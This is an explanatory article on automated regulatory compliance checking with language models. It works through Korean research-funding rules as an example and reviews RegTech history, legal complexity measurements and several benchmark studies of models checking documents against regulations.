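# Automated regulatory compliance checking with language models

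## Compliance questions and the layers of rules that answer them

Automated regulatory compliance checking uses software to work out what rules require of an organisation and whether the organisation meets them. Compliance staff in banks, hospitals, factories and universities have long done this work by hand. The software is a form of RegTech, the technology that organisations use to meet regulatory requirements and that authorities use to monitor and enforce them. For earlier programs, someone first had to translate the rules into code. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can take a question in everyday words and work directly from the text of the rules.

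A typical compliance question is short and practical, such as "May we pay this supplier in advance?" or "Who has to approve this change?" Sometimes one sentence of one law answers it. In other cases the answer depends on several documents of different rank, and a reader who finds only some of them can reach the opposite of the right answer.

### How a statute hands down its details

A statute usually states a duty in general terms and leaves the details to a lower-ranking document, which lawyers call delegation. Amounts, deadlines and forms tend to be set in these lower documents because a minister can amend a notice without parliament, while only parliament can amend a statute. A document's rank in this hierarchy is its authority tier, and a lower tier generally cannot override a higher one.

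South Korea's rules for government-funded research have five tiers. The first is the National Research and Development Innovation Act, *국가연구개발혁신법* (2026), which the Ministry of Science and ICT administers. The second is the president's Enforcement Decree, *국가연구개발혁신법 시행령* (2026), and the third is a short set of Enforcement Rules from the ministry. The fourth is the ministry's notice on spending, the Cost-Use Standards, *국가연구개발사업 연구개발비 사용 기준* (2026). The fifth is a manual, *국가연구개발혁신법 매뉴얼* (2024), which gathers detailed procedures and forms for the people who run projects. The National Research Foundation of Korea's training course on research spending, *국가연구개발사업 연구개발비 관리∙정산 교육* (2026), presents the same order.

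Ju and Lee (2026), in *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering*, built a set of test questions from these rules. They number the tiers from 1 to 5 and count the articles in each document:

| Tier | Document | Articles | What it adds when a project changes its budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, statute | Innovation Act | 42 | The duty to follow the minister's spending standards |
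| 2, decree | Enforcement Decree | 75 | Project accounts, evidence, recovery of misspent money |
| 3, ministerial rule | Enforcement Rules | 4 | Standard forms for the project agreement and the spending report |
| 4, notice | Cost-Use Standards | 125 | Which changes need approval, with amounts and exceptions |
| 5, manual | Innovation Act manual | 40 | Detailed procedures and forms |

A law can delegate to rules more than one tier below it. Article 13(3) of the Innovation Act leaves the permitted uses of research money to the decree, but the next paragraph skips two tiers and refers institutions to the minister's notice. Delegation can also lead outside public law. Under Article 25(6) of the Cost-Use Standards, an institution may use its own internal rules to calculate travel costs for researchers who are not civil servants, so a complete answer about a plane ticket may depend on a document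 that is not in any public database.

A provision is a single unit of a legal text, such as an article or paragraph, that a reader can cite. All the provisions that a full answer needs make up the governing set of the question. (Some papers call it the citation closure.)

### The parts of a rule

An obligation is something that a person or body must or must not do. For instance, Article 28(4) of the Cost-Use Standards obliges the head of a research institution to keep the contract and proof of transfer for money sent to a foreign partner. The strength of an obligation depends on its exact verb. Article 28(6) requires the foreign partner only to endeavour to follow the spending rules, which is a much weaker duty than having to follow them.

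A condition states when an obligation applies, and an exception exempts some of those cases. A threshold is a number that changes which rule applies or what it allows. For example, an institution needs prior approval to buy equipment that was not in its original plan and costs 30 million won or more. Under the Standards, that cost includes value-added tax and installation. An instrument quoted at 28 million won before the 10 percent tax costs 30.8 million with it, so it crosses the threshold even though the quoted price is below it.

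A cross-reference points from one provision to another. Application by reference also extends a rule for one kind of case to another kind and specifies which words to replace. Article 43(6) caps staff performance bonuses at government-funded institutes at 10 percent of the institute's total indirect costs for the year. Article 59 applies Article 43 to other non-profit bodies, with "other non-profit institution" in place of "government-funded institute". Someone from a charitable foundation who searches for its category will find Article 59, which contains no percentage. Companies have a separate rule in Article 69(3), which also sets the cap at 10 percent, but of the indirect costs of the single project, so the resulting cap can be very different.

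### Changing the budget of a joint project

Suppose a Korean university runs a government-funded project with a laboratory in Germany. The project plan sets aside €100,000 for the German partner, or 150 million won at 1,500 won to the euro. The team wants to add €15,000 for extra tests and asks the university's research office what this requires.

The office might start with Article 24 of the Enforcement Decree, which covers how project money is handled. It requires a separate account for each project, payment by a linked card or bank transfer, and evidence for every expense. Ju and Lee trace a delegation from that article to Article 28 of the Cost-Use Standards, which covers payments to foreign partners. The decisive rule is in paragraph 5. An institution that wants to use joint-research money differently from the original plan must first get approval from the head of the government agency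 in charge, then amend the project agreement, and only then budget the new amount. Article 73(1) also includes this change, as item 8 in a list of twelve that need prior approval. Under Article 74, the institution submits the change and its reasons, and the agency replies within 15 days unless it extends the period.

Article 13(4) of the Innovation Act provides the authority for the approval requirement, which Article 24 does not mention. Article 13(4) requires institutions to follow the minister's spending standards, and those standards must cover, among other matters, which changes need prior approval.

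So the team needs approval for its €15,000. It would not need approval under item 8 if the same €100,000 rose to 165 million won only because the won fell to 1,650 to the euro, since Article 28(5) and item 8 both exempt amounts that change only through exchange rates. The exemption would not apply if the team added its extra tests at the same time. It also does not extend to the rest of the list. If the office covers the extra 15 million won by enlarging the project's total budget, it needs approval under item 1, which has no exchange-rate exception.

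The advice changes if the office misses any one link:

- An office that reads only the Act and the decree learns that the parties can make minor changes to an agreement by notification. Article 14(2)3 of the decree counts a change to the outline spending plan as minor, unless it increases indirect costs or research allowances. The office registers the change online and carries on without approval.
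- Without Article 24 of the decree, the team gets its approval but may then pay from the wrong account or keep no evidence.
- Without Article 28(5), the office still learns from Article 73 that it needs approval. It does not learn that it must amend the agreement before it budgets the money.
- Without item 8 of Article 73(1), the office depends on the pointer in Article 28(5), and in the text in force from 11 March 2026 that pointer leads to item 7. Item 7 concerns commissioned research and demands approval only for an increase of 20 percent or more. An extra €15,000 is 15 percent, so the office may conclude that it can go ahead.
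- Without the exchange-rate exception, a team whose costs rose only because the won fell applies for permission that it does not need.
- Without Article 73(2), a government-funded institute does the same for projects in its own basic programme, which that paragraph frees from prior approval.

The incorrect cross-reference is probably left over from an earlier version. The reference in Article 27(3), on commissioned research, is off by one in the same way, which suggests that an item was added to the list without renumbering the references. A later version may have corrected this. The National Research Foundation of Korea's June casebook, *정부연구비 사용 Q&A 사례집* (2026), already relies on a May version of the Standards and warns that interpretations can change with amendments.

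Many questions are simpler than this one. By Ju and Lee's figures, seven of 56 questions from a Korean funding agency's official list had references that crossed from one document to another. But the person asking cannot tell from the question alone whether it involves such references.

### Answering a question and checking a record

The research office needs an explanation, with citations, of what the rules require, but it does not know at the start which provisions matter. If the facts are still hypothetical, a good answer has to cover each possibility. Here, approval is required if the work changes, but item 8 does not require it if only the exchange rate changes.

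To check a document such as the university's contract with the German laboratory, a reviewer usually starts with a list of requirements and goes through the text for each one. The reviewer then gives a verdict on each requirement: the contract meets it, fails it, or does not contain enough information to decide.

Checking a course of conduct requires records of what happened. Korean agencies carry out this kind of check at the end of each project stage. Under Article 26 of the Enforcement Decree, the agency compares the institution's spending report with the permitted uses and the Cost-Use Standards, and it can demand further records if it suspects a breach. With some exceptions, it must recover the full amount the institution spent in violation of the rules. Even a perfectly drafted contract would not be enough for this check, because the agency also has to know whether the approval came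 before the change. For some projects, the decree lets the agency confirm only that the institution submitted its report.

A compliance checker has to decide which provisions apply before checking the contract or the payments, and a mistake in that decision carries over into every verdict.

### Language models and retrieval

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it writes its answer one short piece at a time. It can summarise a regulation or explain an exception in fluent prose that still contains an article number that does not exist. Its training data also ends at some date, so the data for a model whose training ended in July 2026 does not include the amendment of the Korean decree that followed on 18 August.

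Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) looks up the rules when a user asks a question. The system divides a collection of documents into passages, often one per article, and searches for those that best match the question. It then gives the best matches, perhaps ten, to the language model and instructs it to answer from them and cite them. Staff can replace an outdated article without retraining the model, and readers can check the answer against the cited article.

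Article 74 of the Cost-Use Standards, which contains the 15-day period, mentions neither foreign partners nor joint research. A search for passages that resemble the university's question can therefore easily miss it, and the model will then leave the procedure out of its answer.

### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers score such systems by comparing the provisions a system cites with those that govern the question. Suppose four provisions govern the university's question: Article 24 of the decree and Articles 28, 73 and 74 of the Standards. The system correctly cites Articles 28, 73 and 74 but misses Article 24, and it wrongly cites Articles 27 and 29, which concern other kinds of cost.

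Precision is the share of the cited provisions that are correct, here 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60. Recall is the share of the needed provisions that the system finds, here 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. F1 combines them in their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 0.67

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A system that cited all 125 articles of the Standards would keep its recall of 0.75, but its precision would fall to 3 ÷ 125, or 0.024. Its F1 would be about 0.05, while an ordinary average of the two numbers would be 0.39.

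These scores treat every provision as equally important. A system that finds Article 73 and misses Article 24 gets the same recall as one that does the reverse, although Article 73 bears on whether the team needs approval at all. In their main score, Ju and Lee also accept any citation that names the right article, whatever the paragraph or item, so an answer that relied on item 7 of Article 73(1) instead of item 8 would lose nothing. They prioritize precision over recall because, they argue, a missed citation only leaves an answer incomplete, while an invented one creates serious risk. But in the budget example, an office that misses the Cost-Use Standards gets a wrong answer, which is to notify the agency and proceed.

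## RegTech and the case for automating compliance

The Korean research office has to read through nearly 300 articles to find a handful of provisions. For the banks whose needs popularized the term "RegTech" around 2015, the problem was at first that supervisors wanted far more data than bank staff could assemble by hand.

### RegTech after the 2008 financial crisis

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) described RegTech as a branch of fintech, which is the use of technology to deliver financial services. In *FinTech, RegTech, and the Reconceptualization of Financial Regulation*, Arner, Barberis and Buckley (2017) thought this too narrow, because the same methods could also monitor a company's environmental compliance or a haulier's speeding.

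They give four reasons for the growth of RegTech. New rules after the financial crisis required banks to disclose much more data, advances in data science made it possible to sort unstructured data, banks wanted to reduce their compliance costs, and supervisors wanted better tools. Differences in rules between countries made compliance more work. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, publishes 40 recommendations against money laundering, but each country writes them into its own law, and the banking and securities regulators within one country may still have slightly different requirements. Most RegTech products up to 2017 dealt with checks on customers' identity and funds.

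Arner and colleagues also describe an earlier generation, which they call RegTech 1.0. From the 1990s, large banks used statistical models to estimate how much they could lose, and the international capital rules known as Basel II relied heavily on those internal models. In effect, supervisors outsourced part of their job to the firms they supervised. The crisis showed that the models had given both banks and supervisors a false sense of security.

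By 2017, most RegTech still only replaced manual forms with digital ones. Arner and colleagues expected it to go much further, letting supervisors monitor markets in nearly real time and act before a problem became a breach. They did not consider the technology a major obstacle, but thought regulators' capacity to process so much data might be a greater one.

### Measuring the growth of the law

The case for automation usually starts from the claim that there is too much law for people to handle. In *Measuring, Monitoring, and Managing Legal Complexity*, Ruhl and Katz (2015) complain that people constantly make this claim but hardly ever measure it. They cite official estimates that Americans spent 6.1 billion hours and $168 billion complying with the federal tax code in 2012, but don't accept such figures as a measure of complexity. Greeks reportedly spend little time on their taxes, but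 that does not make Greek tax law simple. Ruhl and Katz propose measuring the law itself, for example by the depth of its hierarchy and the pattern of its cross-references.

*Complex societies and the growth of the law* (Katz, Coupette and colleagues, 2020) measures how federal statutes in the United States and Germany grew from 1994 to 2018. It represents each year's statutes as a network in which the nodes are chapters, sections or paragraphs and the links record which nodes contain or cite others. American statutes grew from 14.0 to 21.2 million words, or 51 percent, and their cross-references grew by 53 percent. German statutes grew by 64 percent in words and 81 percent in cross-references. The main source of growth in both countries was the welfare state, followed by taxation, so the growth extends well beyond the reaction to one financial crisis.

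Statutes are only the top tier, however. Coupette, Beckedorf and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Law Over Time*, added federal regulations, the rules that the executive makes under powers from a statute, and covered 1998 to 2019. The last column below divides their counts of references by their counts of words:

| Body of law | Words, 1998 to 2019 | Growth in words | Growth in references within that body | References per 1,000 words |
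|---|---|---|---|---|
| US statutes | 15.2 to 21.4 million | 41% | 40% | 5.3 to 5.2 |
| US regulations | 43.9 to 84.3 million | 92% | 159% | 3.1 to 4.1 |
| German statutes | 5.0 to 7.7 million | 54% | 67% | 17.3 to 18.8 |
| German regulations | 3.9 to 5.4 million | 39% | 41% | 8.6 to 8.7 |

Statutes and regulations grew in volume in both the United States and Germany. The claim that the law also became more tangled holds mainly for American regulations, where references grew much faster than text. The number of references relative to text rose only slightly in German statutes and hardly changed in American statutes and German regulations. References from regulations to statutes grew by about 80 percent in both countries. In Germany, this was about twice the growth in the text of the regulations.

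These counts are probably too low. Coupette and colleagues included only references that name particular sections in a standard format. They left out references to whole chapters, references to acts by their popular names, and terms defined elsewhere, and such references are common in American regulations.

However, a reader's work does not grow in proportion to the number of references, because many of them lead to the same few sections. More than 2,700 references in American federal law point to a single section on public information. In 2019, about 45 percent of American sections and fewer than 30 percent of German ones had no counted link to any other section. Similarly, most questions on the Korean funding agency's list involved only one document. The hard cases are a minority, though in Germany the most-cited sections increasingly cite other sections, so a reader who follows one reference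 may well have to follow another.

### Keywords, rule engines and machine-readable reporting

Before language models, the simplest tools banks used to monitor their traders' messages were lists of suspicious terms and basic statistical checks. A trader could evade a list by avoiding the words on it, and an innocent message that contained one would set off an alert. A 2015 Bank of England review, which Arner and colleagues quote, reported that firms had started to move to more advanced analysis.

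In a rule engine, a specialist writes each rule as a condition, such as "if a cash payment exceeds $10,000, file a report", and the engine applies it to every transaction. *Compliance-to-Code* (Li, Chen et al., 2025) describes these systems as precise and easy to explain, but hard to extend and slow to adapt when regulations change. Tax software shows both the strengths and the weaknesses. Ruhl and Katz call a program such as TurboTax a "legal user interface" because it gives the user a series of screens in place of the tax code. The complexity moves to the software company, whose programmers have to trace how a change to one provision affects the others.

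Other researchers tried to automate part of the specialist's reading. Sleimi and colleagues (2018) drew up a common set of legal metadata, which are labels that mark who must act in a provision, what they must do, under what condition and with what exception. They also wrote extraction rules that assign the labels based on sentence grammar. In the Korean rule on joint research, the labels would mark the institution as the actor, the approval as the required action and the departure from the original plan as the condition. The labels make a provision easier to search and compare, but someone still has to decide whether it applies to a given case.

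British regulators tried to change how they published rules by writing reporting instructions as code that a bank's computers could carry out directly. The FCA's *Digital regulatory reporting* traces the idea to a hackathon in November 2016. The first pilot ran from June to December 2018. According to the Bank of England's *Digital Regulatory Reporting Pilot Phase 1* (2019), the prototype handled two reports, one on domestic mortgages and one on a bank's Common Equity Tier 1 ratio, which compares its highest-quality capital with its risk-weighted assets. A second pilot followed from February to October 2019. Seven institutions took part over the two phases, including Barclays, HSBC and Nationwide, according to the FCA's *Digital Regulatory Reporting Pilot Phase 2 Viability Assessment*.

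The regulators' lists of unfinished work suggest why the pilots were hard to extend. The FCA's *Digital Regulatory Reporting Pilot Phase 1 Report* left open which reports suited the method, whether it was worth the investment, how best to write the code and how to standardise firms' data. The Bank of England's *Digital Regulatory Reporting Pilot Phase 2* still listed common data standards as future work, along with a review of the legal implications of writing instructions as code.

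The data problem is that banks may define the same term differently. If one bank dates a mortgage from the day of the offer and another from the day it pays out the money, the same code will count different loans at the two banks. The discrepancy is easy to miss because both reports will look correct. Each additional report requires banks to agree on more definitions. The legal problem is that the code and the written rule may conflict, and a bank needs to know which one binds it. According to the FCA's *PA Consulting Digital Regulatory Reporting review*, the regulators also hired outside consultants to look for an approach that would deliver value quickly at the lowest cost, so the economics were evidently still unsettled.

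Even if the pilots had succeeded completely, they would have covered only reporting, where the bank already knows which report it must file. They did not include the research office's task of working out which rules apply to a plan.

### What compliance technology costs

Most of the well-known figures on compliance costs come from organisations with something to sell or a rule to oppose. Arner and colleagues repeat a fintech news site's estimate that financial institutions spend more than $70 billion a year on compliance. They also cite a report from the Institute of International Finance, which represents the industry, that JPMorgan Chase added 13,000 employees at a cost of $2 billion between 2012 and 2014. These numbers may be roughly right, but they don't show how much of the spending software could save. Arner and colleagues rely on a law firm and the consultancy Deloitte for the claim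 that automation promises large savings, and both firms advise companies on such projects.

Better evidence comes from *RegTech* (Charoenwong, Kowaleski and colleagues, 2024), which studies American broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for themselves and their customers. In 2014 the Securities and Exchange Commission began requiring the roughly 5 percent of these firms that hold customers' assets to report on their internal controls. The study uses the other firms, which did not have to report, as a comparison group over the eight years around the change.

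The affected firms were 16 percent more likely to install, for the first time, large software systems that combine a company's records. They also used 19 percent more servers. Their IT budgets rose by 24 percent and their profits fell by 14 percent. Small firms suffered most. Their IT budgets rose by 30 percent and their profits fell by 24 percent, according to Collier's *Regulatory Tech Costs Can Have Benefits, Too*, a summary from the University of Texas. Acquisitions increased, and the market became more concentrated.

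The rule also had an unintended benefit. Once a firm had good central records, it could add tools for managing communications and customer relations, and the likelihood of a customer complaint or employee misconduct fell by four percentage points. The savings were modest, and at the smallest firms the damages avoided were less than a tenth of the increase in the IT budget.

This study looks at what happens when a rule forces firms to buy technology. It had no comparison group of firms that met the same requirement by hand, so it cannot show whether automation is cheaper than manual compliance. The results are evidence against assuming that RegTech pays for itself, at least for a small firm in its first years. The firms bought record-keeping systems, which differ from software that reads rules and probably cost more.

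### Judgement and the appearance of compliance

The main objection to automated compliance is that many rules require judgement. Lawyers call a standard open-textured when its wording does not settle in advance which cases it covers. Money-laundering law contains both such standards and fixed thresholds. A bank may have to report every cash transaction above $10,000, which is easy to automate, but it also has to report suspicious transactions, including those that are merely unusual for the account.

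To automate the duty to report suspicious activity, a bank has to replace "suspicious" with something measurable, such as deposits doubling in a month. That rule will flag a florist whose deposits double every February because of Valentine's Day, and it will miss a launderer who keeps each monthly increase to 90 percent. Because the bank's records will show that staff reviewed every alert on time, the bank will look compliant even when it misses laundering, and its managers may well believe that it is compliant.

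The history of Basel II suggests this worry is realistic. One aim of its internal-ratings method was to tie banks' capital more closely to their risks. Arner and colleagues write that banks mostly achieved this by moving assets off their balance sheets. This improved the reported figures but left much of the risk in place.

One reply is that open texture is less common in daily work than it appears from the statute. Ju and Lee point out that each lower tier of the Korean research rules turns the open-textured mandates of the tier above into procedures. A general duty to follow the spending standards becomes a list of twelve changes that need approval. This reply holds where drafters have done this, but some vagueness remains even in the lower tiers. For example, the fourth tier requires the foreign partner to "endeavour" to follow the spending rules, without defining that duty numerically.

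Arner and colleagues also propose giving supervisors direct access to firms' data so that they can form their own opinion instead of trusting a report. That would make it harder to satisfy a supervisor with good paperwork alone. However, it would not settle what counts as suspicious, and supervisors who analyse more data keep finding that they need still more. The broker-dealer study gives some support to the view that compliance spending changes how firms behave, because the complaints that declined were unrelated to the reports the rule required. But the study did not examine whether customers' assets became safer, which was the purpose of the rule.

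A more modest position is to automate only the rules that allow it. Li and colleagues did this when they built a set of Chinese financial rules for testing language models. They left out extremely ambiguous regulations, on which even expert legal opinion was unavailable, and wrote programs only for requirements that a computer could assess. This seems sensible, provided that the output also lists the rules nobody checked. Otherwise a manager who sees forty passed checks may not notice that the two vaguest and most important duties are missing.

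### The reading that language models were to take over

All the earlier tools depended on a person reading the rules first and rereading them after an amendment. When IBM agreed to buy the compliance consultancy Promontory in 2016, it planned to have Promontory's 600 consultants teach the rules to Watson, IBM's artificial intelligence system.

Language models raised the hope of skipping most of that preparation. Li and colleagues describe the expectation that models would parse regulations directly and handle a wider range of texts than hand-written rules could. Ju and Lee hoped that models would relieve compliance staff of procedural questions whose answers span several tiers, provided the model links every claim to the article that supports it. In practice, the model has to find the relevant provisions, identify the duties and exceptions, compare them with a document or a set of facts,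 and draft an answer with citations.

Almost no one in this literature proposes leaving the whole decision to the model. Li and colleagues note that a model's answers can vary between runs and that its reasoning is hard to inspect, which is awkward when an auditor may later review the work. Many developers therefore combine the model with fixed rules or human oversight, and some have it write code that people can test before use.

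## Checking a document against rules chosen in advance

The easiest compliance task for a language model is comparing one document with rules that someone has already selected. If the university's research office already knew that Article 28 of the Cost-Use Standards governed its contract with the German laboratory, the model would not have to search five tiers of rules. It would still have to work out what the article requires, find the relevant passages in the contract and decide whether they satisfy it.

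### Splitting a rule into questions

Most systems begin by breaking a rule into requirements that a reader can test one at a time. Roman, Rafferty and Devereux (2026), in *CTRAG*, built such a system and tested it at a Big Four professional services firm. They used 240 "controls", each made up of a question and instructions for the reviewer. In a typical control, the question is whether a company's procedures assign staff roles for responding to security incidents, and the reviewer must confirm that the policy names those roles and that someone has reviewed it in the past 12 months. For each question, the program uses RAG to find relevant passages in the company's 45 PDF files, gives them to the model with some worked examples, and prompts it for a pass or a fail.

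The system reached an F1 of 0.78 and a recall of 0.85 when measured against the verdicts of compliance analysts who had already checked the same controls by hand. These scores imply a precision of about 0.72. Roman and colleagues present the high recall as a safeguard against missed failures. But if recall here means the share of failed controls that the system caught, it still missed about 15 of every 100, and more than a quarter of its alarms were false.

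Splitting a rule also shows where the errors come from. *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses* (Hamotskyi, Gautam and Hänig, 2026) studies how the German central bank decides whether it can accept a security as collateral. It uses six criteria, including that the issuer must repay the principal in full at maturity and that the debt must not rank below the issuer's other debts. For the simpler criteria, the model first copies out the relevant passage and puts the value in a standard form. It then assesses only that extract in a separate step, which reduces the chance that it relies on information about the issuer from its training. Ordinary code then combines the six results.

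Of two models from 2024, Llama-3.3-70B reached a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.80, and Command-R reached 0.91 and 0.82. A security has to meet all six criteria, so small errors on individual criteria add up. Llama recognised that the repayment criterion was met in 91 percent of the eligible prospectuses and that the ranking criterion was met in 87 percent, and it made no such errors on the other four. If the errors are independent, Llama should approve 0.91 × 0.87 = 79 percent of eligible securities, which is close to its actual recall of 0.80.

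Hamotskyi and colleagues describe this as a cautious system that minimises false acceptances, which seems too generous. About 71 percent of the test prospectuses were eligible, so a program that accepted everything would have a precision of 0.71. The model's precision is 0.90, so one in ten of the securities it accepts is ineligible, and a central bank that reviewed only the rejections would miss them.

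### Ranking differences for a supervisor

A pass or fail verdict does not suit every document. The prospectus for a bank's bond differs from the capital rules in dozens of places, and most of the differences are harmless details or choices that the rules allow. In *Supervisory screening with large language models*, Perez-Cruz, Rishabh and Uchil (2026) had a model list such differences and ranked them by how consistently the model found them. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks, published the method in August 2026.

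They looked at Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, which count towards a bank's regulatory capital because they absorb losses in a crisis. If the bank's capital falls below a set level, or the authorities decide that the bank is no longer viable, the bonds lose value or turn into shares. The capital rules specify what the terms of such a bond must provide, and the prospectus contains the actual terms. The procedure has five steps:

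1. An analyst gives the model the applicable regulations, the prospectus and a fixed set of instructions.
2. The model pairs passages that deal with the same requirement, quotes both and labels each difference as a narrowing, expansion, omission, ambiguity or contradiction.
3. The analyst repeats this in five separate sessions, so that no run has access to the results of another.
4. The analyst merges equivalent findings and ranks them by the number of runs in which they appear.
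5. Supervisors and lawyers decide whether the rules permit each difference and whether it matters.

The labels only describe how the texts differ. In *Online annex for BIS Bulletin no 134*, Perez-Cruz and colleagues illustrate an omission with a rule that requires loss absorption without delay and in any case within one month. One prospectus kept the one-month limit but left out "without delay", and another kept "without delay" but left out the limit.

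The main test used GPT-5.5 Pro on the prospectuses of ten large European banks. It produced 576 findings, which were merged into 193 differences. Of these, 45 appeared in all five runs, 34 in four, 27 in three, 31 in two and 56 in only one. An average run contained about 112 of the 193, so a single run would have missed a large part of the list. The 79 differences that appeared in at least four runs made up the main list for review. About two thirds of them concerned the events that trigger losses for bondholders.

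The model was tested on two older cases with known problems. Swiss rules required the terms of AT1 bonds to permit a write-off before a failing bank received public support. Credit Suisse's 2014 prospectus counted only support that had improved the bank's capital adequacy or was about to improve it. The model labelled this a narrowing of the rule in all five runs. In March 2023 Credit Suisse received emergency liquidity, and the Swiss regulator ordered it to write down AT1 bonds with a face value of about 16.5 billion francs. Bondholders went to court over whether emergency liquidity met the prospectus's condition, and the case was still open in August 2026.

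The other case was Yes Bank in India, whose 2013 bond required shareholders to absorb losses before bondholders. India's central bank dropped that requirement from its rules in 2015. In all five runs, the model flagged the 2013 terms as contradicting the later rules. It did not report this problem for the bank's 2016 and 2017 bonds, which followed the new rules. The bank's rescue in 2020 wiped out the later bonds, worth 84.15 billion rupees, but not the 2013 bond.

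A model trained on recent news might remember these disputes, so Perez-Cruz and colleagues removed names, dates and other identifiers from the documents. In a further test, they left the names in but rewrote either the prospectus or the regulation so that the two agreed. The finding disappeared whichever text they edited. This is good evidence that the model was responding to the wording it was given.

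The procedure found both known problems, but nobody knows how many others it missed, because no expert had independently listed the differences in these prospectuses. No panel judged how many of the 79 differences mattered. Perez-Cruz and colleagues write that authorities need both numbers before they use the method routinely. The ranking also measures consistency, which is not the same as importance. A model can misread a clause the same way five times, or notice a serious problem only once. Some examples in the annex did not reach the four-run cut-off.

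### Agreement with legal experts

Measuring how often a model's verdicts are right requires expert verdicts on the same documents. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) collected expert verdicts for the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to assess their compliance before selling them. Hardly any real documentation for such assessments is public, so Marino and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write 120 excerpts of documentation for fictional systems used for tasks such as credit scoring and exam proctoring. Each excerpt concerns a single article of the Act, on risk management, data governance, record keeping, human oversight, or accuracy and cybersecurity. The researchers intended a third of the excerpts to comply with the relevant article and the rest to breach it.

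Six law students, law graduates and lawyers scored the excerpts, and three of them read each one. A score of 1 meant a very low probability of compliance and 5 a very high one. Ten models then received the same excerpts and articles, with very similar instructions. The table compares each model with the median expert. Agreement is a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. Bias is the average of the model's score minus the expert score, so a positive number means the model was too lenient. Mean error is the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction.

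| Model | Agreement | Bias | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | −0.225 | 0.458 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | −0.067 | 0.450 |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | +0.242 | 0.475 |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | +0.458 | 0.558 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | −0.150 | 0.600 |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | +0.492 | 0.592 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | −0.108 | 0.625 |
| o3 | 0.723 | −0.192 | 0.658 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | +0.258 | 0.692 |
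| o3 mini | 0.624 | +0.742 | 0.775 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores were within one point of the experts' scores on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

The direction of the errors matters as much as their size, because a lenient checker misses breaches. The weakest model, o3 mini, gave higher scores than the experts on 54.2 percent of the excerpts and lower scores on only 1.7 percent. GPT-4o ranked the excerpts in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.842 compared with 0.856 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its scores were almost half a point too high. When Marino and colleagues told GPT-4o to be harsh and critical, the bias shrank but all the other measures got worse.

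The experts often disagreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.651, where 1 is perfect agreement, and it would have been 0.786 without two annotators who leaned in opposite directions. One excerpt on credit scoring received a 1 and two 5s. The median was 5, so a model that also gave it a 1 would be four points off, even though the dissenter may have been right. Courts had not yet interpreted the Act, and the technical standards meant to supply its details were unfinished. Once a model agrees with the median this closely, an even higher score may only mean that its ratings match this panel's habits more closely.

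### Training a small model on the rules

In AIReg-Bench, the models worked from the text of the law. Experts can instead write out what counts as meeting each requirement. Xu, Arodi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Judging by the Rules* for the statements that companies publish under Australia's Modern Slavery Act. The model had to decide whether a given sentence met each of nine criteria. Under the criterion on remedies, for example, a sentence counts if it describes what the company does about cases of modern slavery, even hypothetical ones, but not if it is about reducing the risk of such cases.

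Xu and colleagues trained a small model called CALLM, with 3 billion parameters. During training, they rewarded it for the right format, the right answer, and an explanation that a separate model judged to follow the experts' rules. CALLM reached an average F1 of 0.639, compared with 0.559 for the same model trained without that judge, so the feedback on explanations seems to have helped.

CALLM also beat GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, which scored 0.617 when given three worked examples. This advantage depends on a single criterion, the description of risks, on which CALLM scored 0.712 and GPT-4o 0.450. Averaged over the other eight criteria, GPT-4o scored slightly higher, at 0.638 to CALLM's 0.630. CALLM performed similarly on British and Canadian statements without further training, scoring 0.620 and 0.617.

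Five volunteers, two of whom knew the field, compared the two models' explanations and preferred CALLM's in 74 percent of their votes. But a convincing explanation can support a wrong verdict. For example, one company's statement reported that the boards of the three reporting entities had approved it. CALLM wrongly accepted this and gave a well-organized list of reasons, but it failed to apply the special conditions for joint statements.

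With scores at this level, a person still has to make the decision. *AIMSCheck* (2025), an earlier system for the same kind of statement, breaks the assessment into several levels and leaves the final verdict to experts. Even a system that read these statements perfectly would establish only what a company disclosed, and the conditions in its suppliers' factories could be quite different.

### What the test documents leave out

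The excerpts in AIReg-Bench are tidier than real files. GPT-4.1-mini wrote each one from an article and a plan for how a fictional system should comply with it or breach it. The legal experts found the excerpts plausible, with a median rating of 4 out of 5, but plausible excerpts may still be unrepresentative. In a real company, the evidence may be scattered over several documents that contradict each other, or nobody may have written it down. Real assessors can also question staff and inspect the software. Marino and colleagues point out that a developer who expects a model to read the documentation could write it to get a good score.

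*Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) tested a tool called TERE4AI on the documentation of two real open-source systems. The tool looked for 44 facts relevant to the EU AI Act, and 38 remained unknown for one system and 39 for the other. Most of the expert reviewers accepted every fact the tool proposed. With documentation like this, a good checker mostly has to report that the documents do not settle the question, and excerpts written around a planned verdict barely test whether it can.

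Real material can be unrepresentative too. *Can Large Language Models Detect Real-World Android Software Compliance Violations?* (Zhang, Ran and Tang, 2025) introduces CompliBench, a test built from the code of real Android apps. Given a snippet of code, a model must name every article of Brazilian, Singaporean or Canadian privacy law that the snippet violates. Some snippets come from projects with names like AndroidSpyApp and Rafel Rat, which are not typical of the code a compliance department reviews. Every snippet also violates something, so the test cannot measure how often a model flags lawful code.

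Six models from 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.35 and 0.40 on the snippets, on a combined scale from 0 to 1 that penalises uneven results across the three laws. In another task, the models had to link files, modules and single lines to articles, with only a little surrounding code. Their scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.34. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 0.39 to 0.06, so a good result on prepared snippets is a poor guide to how a model will perform on a whole project.

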